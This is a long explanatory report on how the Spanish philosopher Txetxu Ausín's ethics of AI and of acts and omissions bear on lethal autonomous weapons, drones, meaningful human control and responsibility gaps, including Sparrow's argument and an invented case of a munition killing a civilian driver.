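# Txetxu Ausín on military drones, lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

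## Who Txetxu Ausín is and what an autonomous weapon is

Txetxu Ausín is a Spanish philosopher at the Institute of Philosophy of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. He works on public ethics, bioethics, human rights and the philosophy of new technologies, including robotics and artificial intelligence. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, but without substantive progress, according to *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025), published in the Spanish magazine Telos.

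Ausín is not a weapons specialist. His general work on responsibility and law bears on the problems that autonomous weapons raise, but he mostly leaves readers to make the connection themselves.

### Ausín's career

Ausín earned his doctorate at the University of the Basque Country in 2000, in a programme on logic and the philosophy of science, and has held a tenured research post at the CSIC since 2007. He founded *Dilemata*, an online journal of applied ethics. In his CV of May 2020, he still described himself as its director and as head of his institute's Applied Ethics Group (Ausín Díez, 2020).

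Ausín's work on omissions is the part of his record closest to the question of who is responsible for what a machine does. From 2015 to 2018 he led a project, with 60,500 euros from the Spanish government, on what lawyers call commission by omission. This is when a person who fails to act counts as having caused the harm, as when a parent lets a child starve. In 2018 he and the philosopher Rosana Triviño published a book on responsibility for acts and omissions.

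His work on robots has a different background. He worked on two European projects that began in 2018: INBOTS, on inclusive robotics, and EXTEND, on devices that connect to the nervous system. Judging by their titles, his papers on robots and related devices from those years cover brain-computer interfaces in rehabilitation, robots for children, and assistive machines for older and disabled people, but not armed robots.

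According to his later CV (Ausín Díez, 2023), he also sat on the Basque government's public ethics commission from 2017 to 2021, presided over the Spanish Philosophy Network (Red Española de Filosofía) from 2019 to 2021, and became president of the CSIC's ethics committee in 2022. He has since left the committee. In September 2025, the Institute for Neurosciences (IN CSIC-UMH) announced in *Juan Manuel Galcerán Sáez, new Chair of the CSIC Ethics Committee* (2025) that Galcerán, a molecular biologist, had succeeded him. The committee advises the CSIC's leadership on research ethics, so the post gave Ausín no particular say in Spanish arms policy.

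As director of the Institute of Philosophy, he opened a meeting of Spanish moral and political philosophers in Madrid on 12 February 2026, according to the programme of AEEFP's *Jornada de Ética y Filosofía Política* (2026). He also seems to have been promoted since February 2023. A short biography that the Basque institute Globernance posts beside the OECD's *Research Ethics and New Forms of Data for Social and Economic Research* gives his rank as *investigador científico*, one step above the rank he held then. His recent work on artificial intelligence has turned to affection, intimacy and grief, the subjects of *Conferencia inaugural. La transformación de los afectos por la inteligencia artificial* (Ausín Díez, 2025), a lecture that opened a bioethics congress.

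### The tasks of an attack

Armed forces break an attack down into a chain of tasks, and the easiest way to tell one kind of weapon from another is to ask who performs each of them. Font Gregori (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, counts five. (Tica Font Gregori has written on armed drones for the Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona, and she is a critic of autonomous weapons.)

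In an attack on a lorry, *find* is the search, which yields a list of possible targets, such as every vehicle on a stretch of road. *Fix* is picking the lorry from that list, *track* is following it as it moves, *target* is the decision to attack it, and *engage* is the strike. The terms come from American doctrine, where "fix" means determining the target's position and a sixth step, assessing the result, follows the strike. This report follows Font Gregori in using "fix" for the choice of the target.

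She singles out fix and target as the critical tasks. In all conventional military systems, soldiers perform both, no matter how much machinery helps them with the rest. This is because whoever chooses the lorry and then decides to destroy it needs some reason to believe it carries ammunition and not bread.

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, whether a person or software selects its targets. On a remotely piloted drone, sensors help in the search, and software may hold the aircraft on course or keep the camera on a moving vehicle, but a crew picks the target, decides on the attack and fires. An aircraft can therefore fly its whole route by itself and still not be an autonomous weapon. Writing about autonomous weapons, Font Gregori describes soldiers who wage war in shifts and then go home to dinner and their children's homework, and she warns that such distance may dull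 their sense of responsibility. But a soldier who works shifts at a screen is usually a drone operator, so her objection, if it holds, is an objection to remote control.

Automatic defence systems use radars and other sensors to detect an incoming missile, and fire when it comes within a set distance, without an order from anyone. The usual justification is that there is no time to consult. Font Gregori puts sentry turrets in the same class. South Korea and Israel have installed them along borders and barriers, where they warn intruders and shoot those who do not turn back. The software distinguishes people from animals by preset rules about height, body shape or speed. But Samsung Techwin, which built the South Korean turret, said in 2010 that the turret could not open fire by itself.

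Font Gregori argues that because people wrote the rules, any error comes from misuse or human mistake, and engineers can always find the parameter that failed and correct it. This is a little optimistic, because they may find it only after people have died. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. British investigators later found, among other causes, that Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radar missiles were so broad that a friendly aircraft could match them.

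In an autonomous weapon, software performs all five tasks, including the two critical ones. Font Gregori adds that this is a different kind of software, which forms its picture of the world using deep neural networks, programs that adjust hundreds of millions of parameters to fit large sets of examples. These networks have a margin of error that no one can remove, and when one fails, nobody can identify the neuron responsible. The weapon strikes when its sensor data match a "target profile", such as the shape of a vehicle or a set of personal features. Whoever switches it on does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or where or when.

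| Task | Remotely piloted drone | Automatic defence system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, with sensors | Sensors | Sensors and software, sometimes from a list that people drew up |
| Fix (choose the target) | Crew | Preset rule | Software |
| Track | Crew or software | Software | Software |
| Target (decide to attack) | Crew or its commander | Preset rule; an operator can halt it for a short time | Software; no operator can halt it |
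| Engage | Crew | Machine | Machine |

The border between the last two columns is less firm than the table suggests. Font Gregori draws it by how engineers build the software, whether an operator can still stop the attack, and whether the weapon stays within narrow limits of space and time. These features often go together, but they don't have to. A weapon with hand-written rules can roam for hours beyond anyone's reach, while one with a neural network can wait for a soldier's approval before every shot. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, then the method of programming doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous, and an anti-missile system comes close to fitting the definition. It differs because it guards one place against a narrow class of objects, and an operator can switch it off. Most writers still keep the categories separate.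 *Technological Systems in Today's Wars and Conflicts*, a survey of military robots, treats automatic-response weapons, drones and lethal autonomous systems under separate headings.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature sorts weapons by the human's place in "the loop", the cycle from detecting a target to striking it.

A human is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot strike until a person has chosen the target and approved the attack. One example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that launches its missiles only on its crew's command.

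A human is *on the loop* when the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In Patriot's automatic mode, for example, the battery launches its interceptors unless an operator stops it.

When the human is *out of the loop*, nobody approves the particular attack or can call it off. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is probably the clearest case. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that waits over an area for a target. Soldiers launch it towards an area, where it circles in search of radar signals. When it detects one that matches its stored list, it dives onto the transmitter and explodes. Font Gregori counts loitering munitions among the autonomous weapons that already exist, but she describes an operator who stays involved throughout and makes the decision to attack. By her own five tasks, a munition with such an operator is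 not autonomous, whereas the Harpy is, even though it needs no deep learning to match signals against its list.

Some weapons pass from human to software control during a single attack. Ukrainian forces have used small drones whose operator selects a vehicle on the screen, after which software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. A person performs the "fix" and "target" steps, and software performs "track" and "engage". If a child runs up to the vehicle in the final seconds, there may be no way to call off the attack.

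Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee much thought. Patriot has a mode in which the crew must approve each launch, but the crew that fired on the Tornado, though nominally in the loop, had about a minute to judge a classification the system had already made. Such problems led to the demand for meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand, decide on and be able to stop each use of force. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Insuficiência estrutural do controle humano significativo em armas autônomas*, treats this notion as central to regulating autonomous weapons but also criticises it. Without such control there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a death and no person can fairly be held responsible. The legal questions fall under international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a war may fight and protects those who do not take part.

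### The evidence for Ausín's views

Ausín Díez's 2023 CV lists 31 publications, nine conference contributions and six research projects. Many concern care, the pandemic, health data or loneliness. No title mentions weapons, drones or war, and the closest is a 2022 collective declaration for cooperation, peace and philosophy. The list is a selection and ends in February 2023, so he may have written on the subject elsewhere, but weapons are unlikely to have been a main concern of his.

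The evidence for Ausín's views on autonomous weapons varies in strength. His published texts on artificial intelligence and on security are the most direct, and his explicit statements about war require no inference. His theory of responsibility is less direct evidence because he developed it for other cases. In *¿Por qué ética para la Inteligencia Artificial?*, Ausín (2021) treats responsibility for intelligent machines as something that designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users share, but he does not discuss weapons. His legal proposals in the same article are just as general. He raises the need for new legal instruments for emerging technologies, and he attacks large technology companies for using ethics as an alibi against regulation.

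The 2021 article does not settle whether Ausín would say that responsibility for an autonomous weapon is shared in the same way. The same arguments may well apply, since an autonomous weapon also has designers, a manufacturer and someone who switches it on, and its makers may also prefer a voluntary code to a treaty. But a philosopher can hold that many people share responsibility for a biased hiring program and still think that killing requires one commander who answers for all of it.

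## What Ausín has published on artificial intelligence, war and security

No statement in Spanish by Ausín on drones, military robots or autonomous weapons has been found. He may have made one in Basque, on the radio or at a talk, or under his full legal name, Francisco José Ausín Díez. He usually writes about other subjects for the general public. His 2023 CV lists a 2021 piece about data and the digital cloud for the CSIC's blog in the newspaper *20 Minutos*, and a 2022 article in *The Conversation*, written with six colleagues, on "neurorights", which would protect people's minds from devices that read or alter brain activity. His current projects, CONFIIA and TAILOR, concern ethics, artificial intelligence and health, according to the biography accompanying the OECD report.

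The three texts closest to the subject are the 2021 article on the ethics of artificial intelligence, a 2022 essay on fear and insecurity, and the collective declaration for peace, also from 2022. The article is by far the most informative, although the word *armas* (weapons) appears only once, in the Spanish title of Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful algorithms in civilian life. Ausín divides the article's subject into "the old" (duties that artificial intelligence shares with other technologies), "the new" (duties more particular to it) and "the spurious" (ways in which people misuse talk of ethics).

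Ausín begins by denying that technology is neutral, following Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who argued in 1980 that artefacts can have politics. He writes that the trouble lies in a technology's design and development, not in its "bad use", and that anyone who evaluates it should also ask what forms of power and authority it creates. He therefore cannot consistently accept the common defence of armed drones that a drone is a tool and everything depends on who uses it.

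But this premise does not by itself count against autonomous weapons. If engineers build values into machines, they can try to build in good ones, and Ausín wants them to do so from the start. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed this for weapons, with an "ethical governor" program that checks each planned strike against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. Critics doubt that anyone can write such a program, since it would have to recognise, for instance, that a man is trying to surrender. Someone who agrees with Ausín about design could take either side in that dispute.

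### The old duties

Ausín presents six long-standing duties as minimum requirements: to minimise harm, maximise benefits, respect people's autonomy, protect privacy and personal identity, protect the environment and future generations, and promote inclusion and justice.

The duty to minimise harm covers imposing risk as well as intentional acts, so precaution applies before anyone has been hurt. Ausín asks for a safety standard with a clear procedure for measuring, testing and certifying what a system does, and for special attention to vulnerable groups.

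It is not at all clear how to apply this duty to a weapon. Unlike a care robot that injures someone, a missile that kills the people it was fired at has not malfunctioned. Read literally, a duty not to harm rules out a rifle as much as the radar-hunting Harpy, so it does not explain what is wrong with autonomy in particular. Anyone who is not a pacifist also needs an account of when killing is permissible, which Ausín does not offer in the article.

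One could argue more narrowly that whoever launches a Harpy imposes a risk on anyone near a radar, and that no test can cover every place where the weapon might come down. Ausín's demand for certification would then be very hard to meet. A supporter of military AI could accept the demand and reply that crews make mistakes too. If tests showed that software misidentified fewer people than crews do, the duty to minimise harm would seem to favour the software.

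The duty to maximise benefits is similarly difficult to apply to war. Ausín requires that the potential benefits exceed the risk to "subjects", communities and the environment, and that those who process large amounts of data with AI prove that this is necessary, effective and directed to the common good. This is the language of research ethics, where a patient who bears the risk of a trial may also benefit from the treatment. In war, one side usually gets the benefits while the other bears the risks.

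Ausín comes closest to addressing the delegation of decisions when he discusses autonomy. He writes that people have a right to keep the power to decide which decisions to take, and to exercise their freedom to choose when necessary. The sentence closely resembles one in AI4People, an ethical framework that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018. Floridi's group adds that people may cede a decision when reasons such as efficacy outweigh the loss of control, provided they can take the decision back. Ausín neither repeats nor rejects this claim.

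This right does not by itself rule out autonomous weapons. If it protects the commander's decision, a commander who knowingly launches such a weapon has already exercised it. If it protects the decision of the person under attack, a human pilot does not respect it either. An objection to autonomous weapons based on this right needs the further claim that people must never delegate some decisions, above all the decision to kill. Many campaigners hold this view, but Ausín does not state it.

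### The new duties

The new duties are to explain and audit AI systems, to avoid bias, and to attribute responsibility.

Ausín argues that algorithms that affect important areas of life should be open to audit, and that independent authorities could inspect them so that companies need not publish their trade secrets. In health, policing, criminal justice and welfare, he also wants decisions to be traceable, so that people can identify how a decision came about, who took part in it and what followed. He does not mention defence. He concedes that the results of deep-learning programs are hard to explain, and he asks developers to avoid "black boxes" as far as possible.

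That last qualification matters because Font Gregori describes autonomous weapons as systems built on neural networks of this kind. Ausín's principles, as he words them, do not rule these weapons out. An armed force could achieve some traceability by storing the sensor images, the software version and the name of the officer who launched the weapon. Independent inspection would be harder to arrange because armed forces keep their targeting software secret, though they do the same with much of their other equipment.

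Ausín gives most space to bias. In one of his examples, men appeared in 33 per cent of the training pictures of people cooking, and the trained model exaggerated this imbalance, inferring that 84 per cent of the cooks were women. He also describes police forces in American cities that use algorithms to forecast where crime will occur. Officers go to those places more often and make more arrests there, which seems to confirm the forecast. An air force that sent its surveillance drones mainly to villages where it had already found suspects might create the same feedback loop, though Ausín does not extend the example to war.

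He thinks more data will not solve the problem, because biases never disappear as the sample grows. He adds that this is why they are biases and not confounders, but this is a mistake, because a confounder, a hidden third factor that distorts a comparison, also survives in a large sample. His main point still holds, but he should have contrasted biases with random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

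Some writers on military AI seem to assume the opposite. According to another article in Telos, a NATO research group found that AI in autonomous weapons, which does not suffer combat stress as a pilot does, can pick out patterns in complex data and speed up decisions. The article's case for automation also rests on the claim that more information and perspectives make intelligence less biased.

Ausín and supporters of military AI disagree less than it seems. If analysts have labelled every man digging beside a road as someone planting a bomb, another million pictures with the same labels will teach the software the same mistake. A different kind of source, such as a villager who knows the road crew, can expose it. So Ausín is right about sample size, and a supporter of military AI can accept this and ask for more varied sources. On the separate question of combat stress, a frightened pilot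 and a biased program can both kill the wrong person, and only a comparison of their errors under similar conditions would show which does so more often.

Ausín's warning about a "dictatorship of data", in which institutions judge people by what an algorithm expects them to do and not by what they have done, is probably his passage most relevant to targeting. His examples include illness, traffic accidents and welfare payments, but the warning also gives a reason to object to American "signature strikes", in which drone crews have attacked people whose names they did not know because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with militants. This is not an objection to autonomous weapons as such, because people chose those targets and fired the missiles.

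Ausín also discusses automation bias, the tendency of operators to discount their own judgement in favour of what a machine recommends. He mentions aircraft pilots, and doctors who trust automatic diagnostic tools more than their own perceptions. Automation bias is one more reason why having a person in the loop does not guarantee much thought. A critic of autonomous weapons will conclude that the operator needs more time and better information, while a supporter may conclude that if operators mostly approve whatever the machine proposes, little is lost by removing them.

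Ausín thinks people share responsibility for AI because it involves "many hands and many connected things". He comes closest in the article to treating machines as moral agents when he writes that the responsibility of artefacts parallels their intelligence, so one could speak of degrees of "artefactual responsibility" much as we distinguish degrees of human competence.

The remark is ambiguous. Ausín may mean only that the more capable a machine is, the more ethical scrutiny its design deserves. Or he may mean that the machine bears part of the responsibility, in which case a more capable weapon would carry more of the blame for a wrongful death, and its commander perhaps less. Most critics of autonomous weapons would reject that conclusion. Ausín lists as an open question which responsibilities belong to autonomous entities, to their designers and to those who manage them.

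All three new duties have counterparts in military doctrine. ACAMI's *Ética del uso de la IA en operaciones en el dominio cognitivo* (2026), from Spain's academy of military sciences and arts, lists NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. NATO adopted these principles in October 2021, two months after the journal accepted Ausín's article, and the American defence department has a very similar list. ACAMI also shares Ausín's concern about operators who trust the machine too much, and calls this risk very serious. The United States accepts such principles and still opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, so a government can evidently endorse duties much like Ausín's and keep the weapons.

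### What Ausín calls spurious

Under his last heading, Ausín discusses the abuse of ethics. Citing Floridi, he says there are more than 70 sets of recommendations on the ethics of AI, and he complains that they duplicate one another, create noise, and come from a debate dominated by a few technologically advanced countries. He also objects to treating ethics as a recipe book of good intentions about how to use a technology. He writes that ethics is "basically a question", and that we should use it to ask whether a development makes sense at all.

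This gives some reason to think that NATO's list would not satisfy Ausín. Its principles concern responsible *use*, and a government can adopt them without asking whether it should build the weapon. However, his charge that ethics serves as an alibi is directed at companies. He accuses Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM of spending millions of dollars on "ethical AI" in the form of voluntary practices. A defence ministry can answer that its forces are already subject to binding law, which is often not true of a company with a voluntary code.

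Ausín's own position also contains some tension. In the English abstract, *Why Ethics for Artificial Intelligence?*, he writes that ethical analysis should generate citizens' trust in technologies and foster "their social acceptance". That aim is reasonable for hospital software that deserves trust, but armed forces want public acceptance too, and a general could quote the sentence to support an ethics programme for autonomous weapons. Ausín's demand that ethics question the purpose of a technology is the better guide to what he would say about weapons, because it allows for the answer that nobody should build them.

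Telos reported in 2025 that the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea argue that new prohibitions on autonomous weapons would obstruct innovation. That argument alone would presumably not persuade Ausín, who writes that ethics, and the legal regulation that follows from it, should not be seen as brakes on innovation, and that they promote a use of AI that contributes to peace, prosperity, well-being and justice. But this is the only time he mentions peace in the article, and he does not explain how to secure it, so a believer in deterrence, who thinks that well-armed states keep the peace, could agree with him.

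### Care, fear and security

The four-page 2022 essay appeared in *GALDE*, a Basque magazine, under a title that translates as "Emergencies, insecurity and fear: caring is the answer". It is one of several works in which Ausín connects security with vulnerability. In 2020 he gave a paper called "Ethics, emergency and security" at a congress in Murcia on environmental and climate vulnerability. In 2021 he and Pablo Serra spoke on "caring for a vulnerable world" at a Chilean colloquium on peaceful relations with nature. Judging by these titles, the emergencies he has in mind are at least partly environmental, and none of the titles points to a doctrine of military defence.

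In the 2021 article, Ausín describes the old duties as a shield for people who are fragile and vulnerable in the face of AI, and says that an ethics of care brings obligations to prevent, minimise or mitigate harm. He takes this approach from Joan Tronto, an American political theorist for whom care includes all the work of maintaining and repairing the world we live in, from nursing to public services. On that view, it makes sense to answer fear with care. If people are insecure because they depend on others and may be abandoned, a health service or a reliable neighbour will do more for them than an armed guard. This reasoning is a reconstruction that follows from Tronto's approach and fits Ausín's title.

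An ethics of care gives stronger reasons to object to weapons that hunt people than to automatic systems that intercept rockets. Sara Ruddick, an American philosopher, based an argument for a politics of peace on the experience of raising children. In the same spirit, one could argue that care requires attention to a particular person, which software matching sensor data against a target profile cannot give. But parents also defend their children. An automatic system that destroys a rocket above a block of flats protects extremely vulnerable people, usually without killing anybody, and an ethics of care could hardly condemn it merely because no human approved the launch.

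The 2022 *Declaración Internacional por la Cooperación, la Paz y la Filosofía* is even weaker evidence of Ausín's view on weapons. CECAPFI and UNIMINUTO, a Colombian university, published it as the work of various authors. Someone who signs a collective text may not have written it, and both pacifists and people who believe in armed self-defence can support peace.

### From the general principles to weapons

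In the 2021 article, Ausín endorses responsible research and innovation, a European Union approach in which researchers, companies and citizens work together to align technology with society's values. At least one other writer has applied this approach to military drones. *Dronética y diseño responsable*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Contrastes*, examines the drones' design and purpose, with the aim of redirecting them towards humanitarian and civic ends.

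This is a natural way to extend Ausín's position, but the framework of responsible research and innovation does not require it. The European Commission promoted the framework under Horizon 2020, a funding programme restricted to civil applications, and two Horizon 2020 projects supported Ausín's article. The framework's requirements include public participation and open access to results, and a weapons laboratory can offer little of either. That is a reason to distrust secret military research in general, including research on crewed bombers.

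Supporters of military AI could also cite the article, because Ausín writes that automation could free people from dangerous or alienating tasks. Armed forces often defend drones by saying that they spare pilots the danger of flying over enemy air defences. Ausín could reply that the danger has merely moved from the pilot to the people below, but whether it has depends on the weapon and on what the pilot would otherwise have done.

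In a footnote, Ausín says that he bases the old duties on care, but that consequentialism, virtue ethics or deontology could justify them too. (Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when the results are good.) These theories may well recommend the same safeguards for hospital triage software, but they can disagree about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon reliably killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, and did no greater damage elsewhere, a consequentialist would have to favour it. A deontologist could still refuse to let software choose whom to kill, however low its error rate. Ausín did not have to choose between these theories to write about civilian AI, and he has not said which he would follow in war.

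## Who is responsible when a machine kills, and what human control requires

Ausín's most detailed work on responsibility is about omissions, or failures to act. He was leading KONTUZ!, his project on the subject, when he and Triviño edited *Hacer o no hacer* ("To do or not to do"), according to the publisher's notes on contributors (Plaza y Valdés, *Sobre las autoras y autores*, 2018). The book's subjects include poverty, abortion, euthanasia and the physical restraint of psychiatric patients. Its opening chapter draws distinctions for other purposes, but they also apply to a chain of people involved with a weapon.

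### Doing, not doing, letting happen and making it easier

Ausín, Rodríguez-Arias and Peña (2018), in *Las fronteras difusas de acciones y omisiones*, distinguish omitting an act from simply not doing it, since at any moment there are infinitely many things a person is not doing. Following an earlier definition by Talja, they hold that someone omits an act only if four conditions are met: the person does not perform it, is able to, has an opportunity to, and has at least one reason to. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has therefore omitted a rescue, but a man asleep in another city had no opportunity to attempt one. Omissions also break expectations, which often come from social rules such as the norm of helping anyone in danger.

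Letting something happen is harder to classify. Many people think a doctor may let a patient die but may not kill, on the grounds that only the killer causes the death. Ausín and his co-authors reply with the example of a carer who does not feed a tetraplegic patient. If the carer deserves punishment, an omission can cause a death, and then the doctor who withholds treatment also causes one. So the distinction between acts and omissions cannot by itself separate acceptable cases from criminal ones. They accept that acts and omissions often differ morally, but deny that this is because one is an act and the other an omission.

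They add that in some psychology experiments, about 65 per cent of subjects assigned more moral responsibility for a harmful act than for an omission with the same result. They also cite a psychological finding that people tend to classify conduct they find acceptable as an omission and conduct they condemn as an act, so whether people call something an act or an omission partly depends on the moral judgment that the label is supposed to support.

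The last item in the chapter's subtitle is *facilitar hacer*, making it easier to do. English-speaking philosophers have a similar category, enabling harm, which Barry, Lindauer and Øverland illustrate with a cart on a hill in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. If John pushes the cart and it injures Tom at the bottom, John does harm. If the cart is already rolling and John fails to put a rock in its way, he allows harm. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether John does or allows harm if he removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. Barry and colleagues think he does neither. They think he enables harm, because his action is relevant to the injury but no complete causal process runs from it to Tom.

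They also asked participants to say who should pay compensation. Participants treated a culpable enabler more like someone who does harm, and an innocent one more like someone who allows it. This is evidence of what people think, which may be mistaken.

Ausín and his co-authors report that researchers are considering degrees of causation, and therefore of responsibility. This approach is attractive where many people contribute to a harm. However, Cordón Muñoz (2020), reviewing the book in *Dilemata*, draws on Mar Cabezas's chapter to warn that people may feel less responsible when nobody can trace the harm directly to them.

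### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial here, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

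1. To fight a war justly, a side must be able to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. For a death caused by an autonomous weapon, the candidates are those who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. It would be unfair to blame the designers, because they built a system to make choices that they could not predict.
4. It would be unfair to blame the officer, because the order did not determine what the machine chose.
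5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
6. Therefore nobody is fairly responsible, and it is unethical to use such weapons.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which Sparrow supports with the idea that we owe even our enemies enough respect that somebody should answer for their deaths. But nobody is to blame for some deaths in ordinary wars, as when a gunner takes every precaution and a shell still drifts into a house. A premise that requires someone to blame for every death rules out artillery too. If it requires only that someone can answer for the decision to fire, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon seems to qualify.

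One such reply, in *The Start Button Problem* (2025), is that a commander can be morally to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. On this view, the condition of control holds because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon. The commander also knew that it would operate by itself and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

The reply defeats the claim that autonomy automatically frees commanders of responsibility, but it leaves open how much blame they deserve, which depends on what they knew about the weapon and the place where it was used. Someone who knowingly takes a risk is answerable for taking it, but may not be to blame if the risk was small and the military reason was good. Foreseeing that a weapon may err is also different from ordering the massacre of surrendering soldiers.

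Sparrow's argument has a deeper problem, because premises 3 and 4 are most convincing if the machine really makes its own choices, while premise 5 is most convincing if it is only a machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, criticizes this combination as incoherent. That goes slightly too far, because a child soldier can act for reasons without being fully responsible, though nobody thinks this excuses the officers who armed the child. And a weapon such as the Harpy, which matches radar signals against a list, is autonomous only in the military sense and makes no choices in the sense Sparrow needs.

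*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, separates four gaps in responsibility. In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately take the blame. In a moral accountability gap, those involved cannot explain why the decision came out as it did, and in a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from their institutions. The fourth gap concerns future harm, which nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent. A court could close the culpability gap by convicting a commander, while the victim's family still had no idea why the software selected him as a target.

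### A lorry in a valley

In an invented case, an autonomous munition circles over a farming valley, searching for lorries that carry rocket launchers. Its software classifies a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes as a launcher. An operator's screen shows a small picture, the label "launcher" and a twenty-second countdown. She can stop the attack but does not, and the munition kills the civilian driver. A programmer had trained the software, a commander had set the search area, and an official had licensed the munition's export. Neither Ausín nor his co-authors apply their distinctions to anything like this case.

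The commander acted by launching the munition. If the munition is only a mechanism, launching it is like pushing the cart, because an unbroken process leads from the launch to the driver's death. If the software is an agent with choices of its own, the commander looks more like an enabler. How to describe the act therefore depends on whether the software is an agent, which is also a problem for Sparrow's argument. The commander may also have failed to do something, such as exclude the road to the farms. All four conditions for an omission would hold if the commander had a map of the farms on the desk and time to look at it.

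The programmer's work was a necessary condition of the death, but that alone does little to make the programmer responsible. Ausín and his co-authors note that oxygen is a necessary condition of a fire, though we usually blame the badly extinguished cigarette. The programmer's responsibility depends on whether they did something that made this mistake more likely, or knew of the weakness and kept quiet. If the training pictures contained no lorries carrying pipes and the programmer told nobody, that silence is an omission, probably a serious one. If the programmer reported the problem and a manager deleted the warning, the manager resembles John taking the rock away.

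The official did not kill the driver, but did more than stand by. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, says that a country that sells arms to a dictatorship that terrorises its people contributes to the harm by enabling it. He considers knowingly giving others the means to do harm a particularly problematic way to contribute. An official who had read reports of earlier misidentifications fits this description fairly well, while one who had seen only good test results does not.

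Barry argues that the official can contribute to a death even if another country would have sold the same munition anyway. If ten people push a boulder onto someone when five would have been enough, each contributes to the death, although no single person's push was needed. The same reasoning counts against the idea that responsibility disappears when many people share it.

The operator is the hardest case. She did not press the button, although she was able to and twenty seconds nominally gave her the opportunity. The driver was a civilian, which was an excellent reason to stop the attack, but she may have had no way of knowing it. If only reasons she could have known about count, she omitted nothing if the pipes looked like a launcher in the picture, but she did omit to stop the attack if they were plainly visible as pipes. She was also expected to act, since the army put her there to stop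 mistaken attacks. In his work on health care, Ausín ties blame for an omission to the breach of a duty of this kind, using the example of the Spanish state's exclusion of undocumented migrants and others from care.

In a variant of this case, the munition attacks only if she presses a button to approve. She sees the same picture for the same twenty seconds, presses the button, and the driver dies. Because she has now acted, many people will judge her more harshly if the experiments that Ausín and his co-authors cite apply here, and she may judge herself more harshly too. An army that replaces approval with a veto can therefore make operators feel less responsible without changing what they know or what happens to the driver.

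Nobody in the story may have done anything wrong. The programmer may have reported every known weakness, the commander may have had good evidence that the road was empty, the operator may have seen a convincing picture, and the official may have had a file that showed no problems. In that case the driver's death is an accident, as with the drifting shell, and nobody is to blame. In practice, the danger is that an inquiry will blame the operator anyway because she was closest. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this position, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

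### What would make the operator answerable

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Moliner González (2024) gives its three requirements in *Ética y control humano significativo en sistemas de armas autónomos letales*. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the area, the targets and the weapon's effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the results.

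Whether the attack in the valley case involved a positive human action depends on when it began. It did if the attack began when the commander launched the munition, but not if it began when the munition turned towards the lorry, because the operator only failed to stop it. A small labelled picture is also poor information about a farming valley.

Juan A. Moliner, who published his paper with Spain's academy of military sciences and arts but speaks for himself, wants human judgement throughout a weapon's life, not just control at the moment of attack. He thinks designers should allow for unexpected circumstances, and planners should consider where the weapon will operate, since telling soldiers from civilians is much harder in a city than on the open sea. He also notes that operators may respond differently to the equivalent statements "95 per cent likely to be an enemy" and "5 per cent likely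 not to be". Whoever designs the screen therefore has some influence over what the operator decides.

Moliner holds that only human beings can bear legal and moral responsibility for what these weapons do, and that they bear more of it as the weapons become more autonomous. Ramos-Zaga holds that greater autonomy leaves less room for moral responsibility. They are partly answering different questions. Moliner says who ought to answer for a weapon that its users chose to leave unsupervised, while Ramos-Zaga asks whether anyone still has the knowledge and control that would make blame fair. As weapons become more autonomous, a commander can have a greater duty to take care and still, after taking it, be less able to predict the result.

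Ramos-Zaga, a lawyer in Lima, criticizes each of the three requirements. He argues that operators in complex situations receive more data than they can process, and may not understand the data they have. Pressing the final button involves little action of the operator's own, because designers have already fixed most of what the operator can do. When responsibility is spread over the whole life of a system, it is hard to say whether the designer, the politician who approved it or the operator should answer. He considers the operator's responsibility illusory if the operator watches without a real ability to intervene.

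He is right about the operator in the valley, but his evidence is too weak to support his claim that control fails *structurally*. He relies, for instance, on 1999 research into automation bias by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues. It shows that people often defer to a machine, but not that they always will, whatever their training, workload or available time. An operator who supervises one munition at sea for ten minutes is in a very different position from one who watches thirty over a town.

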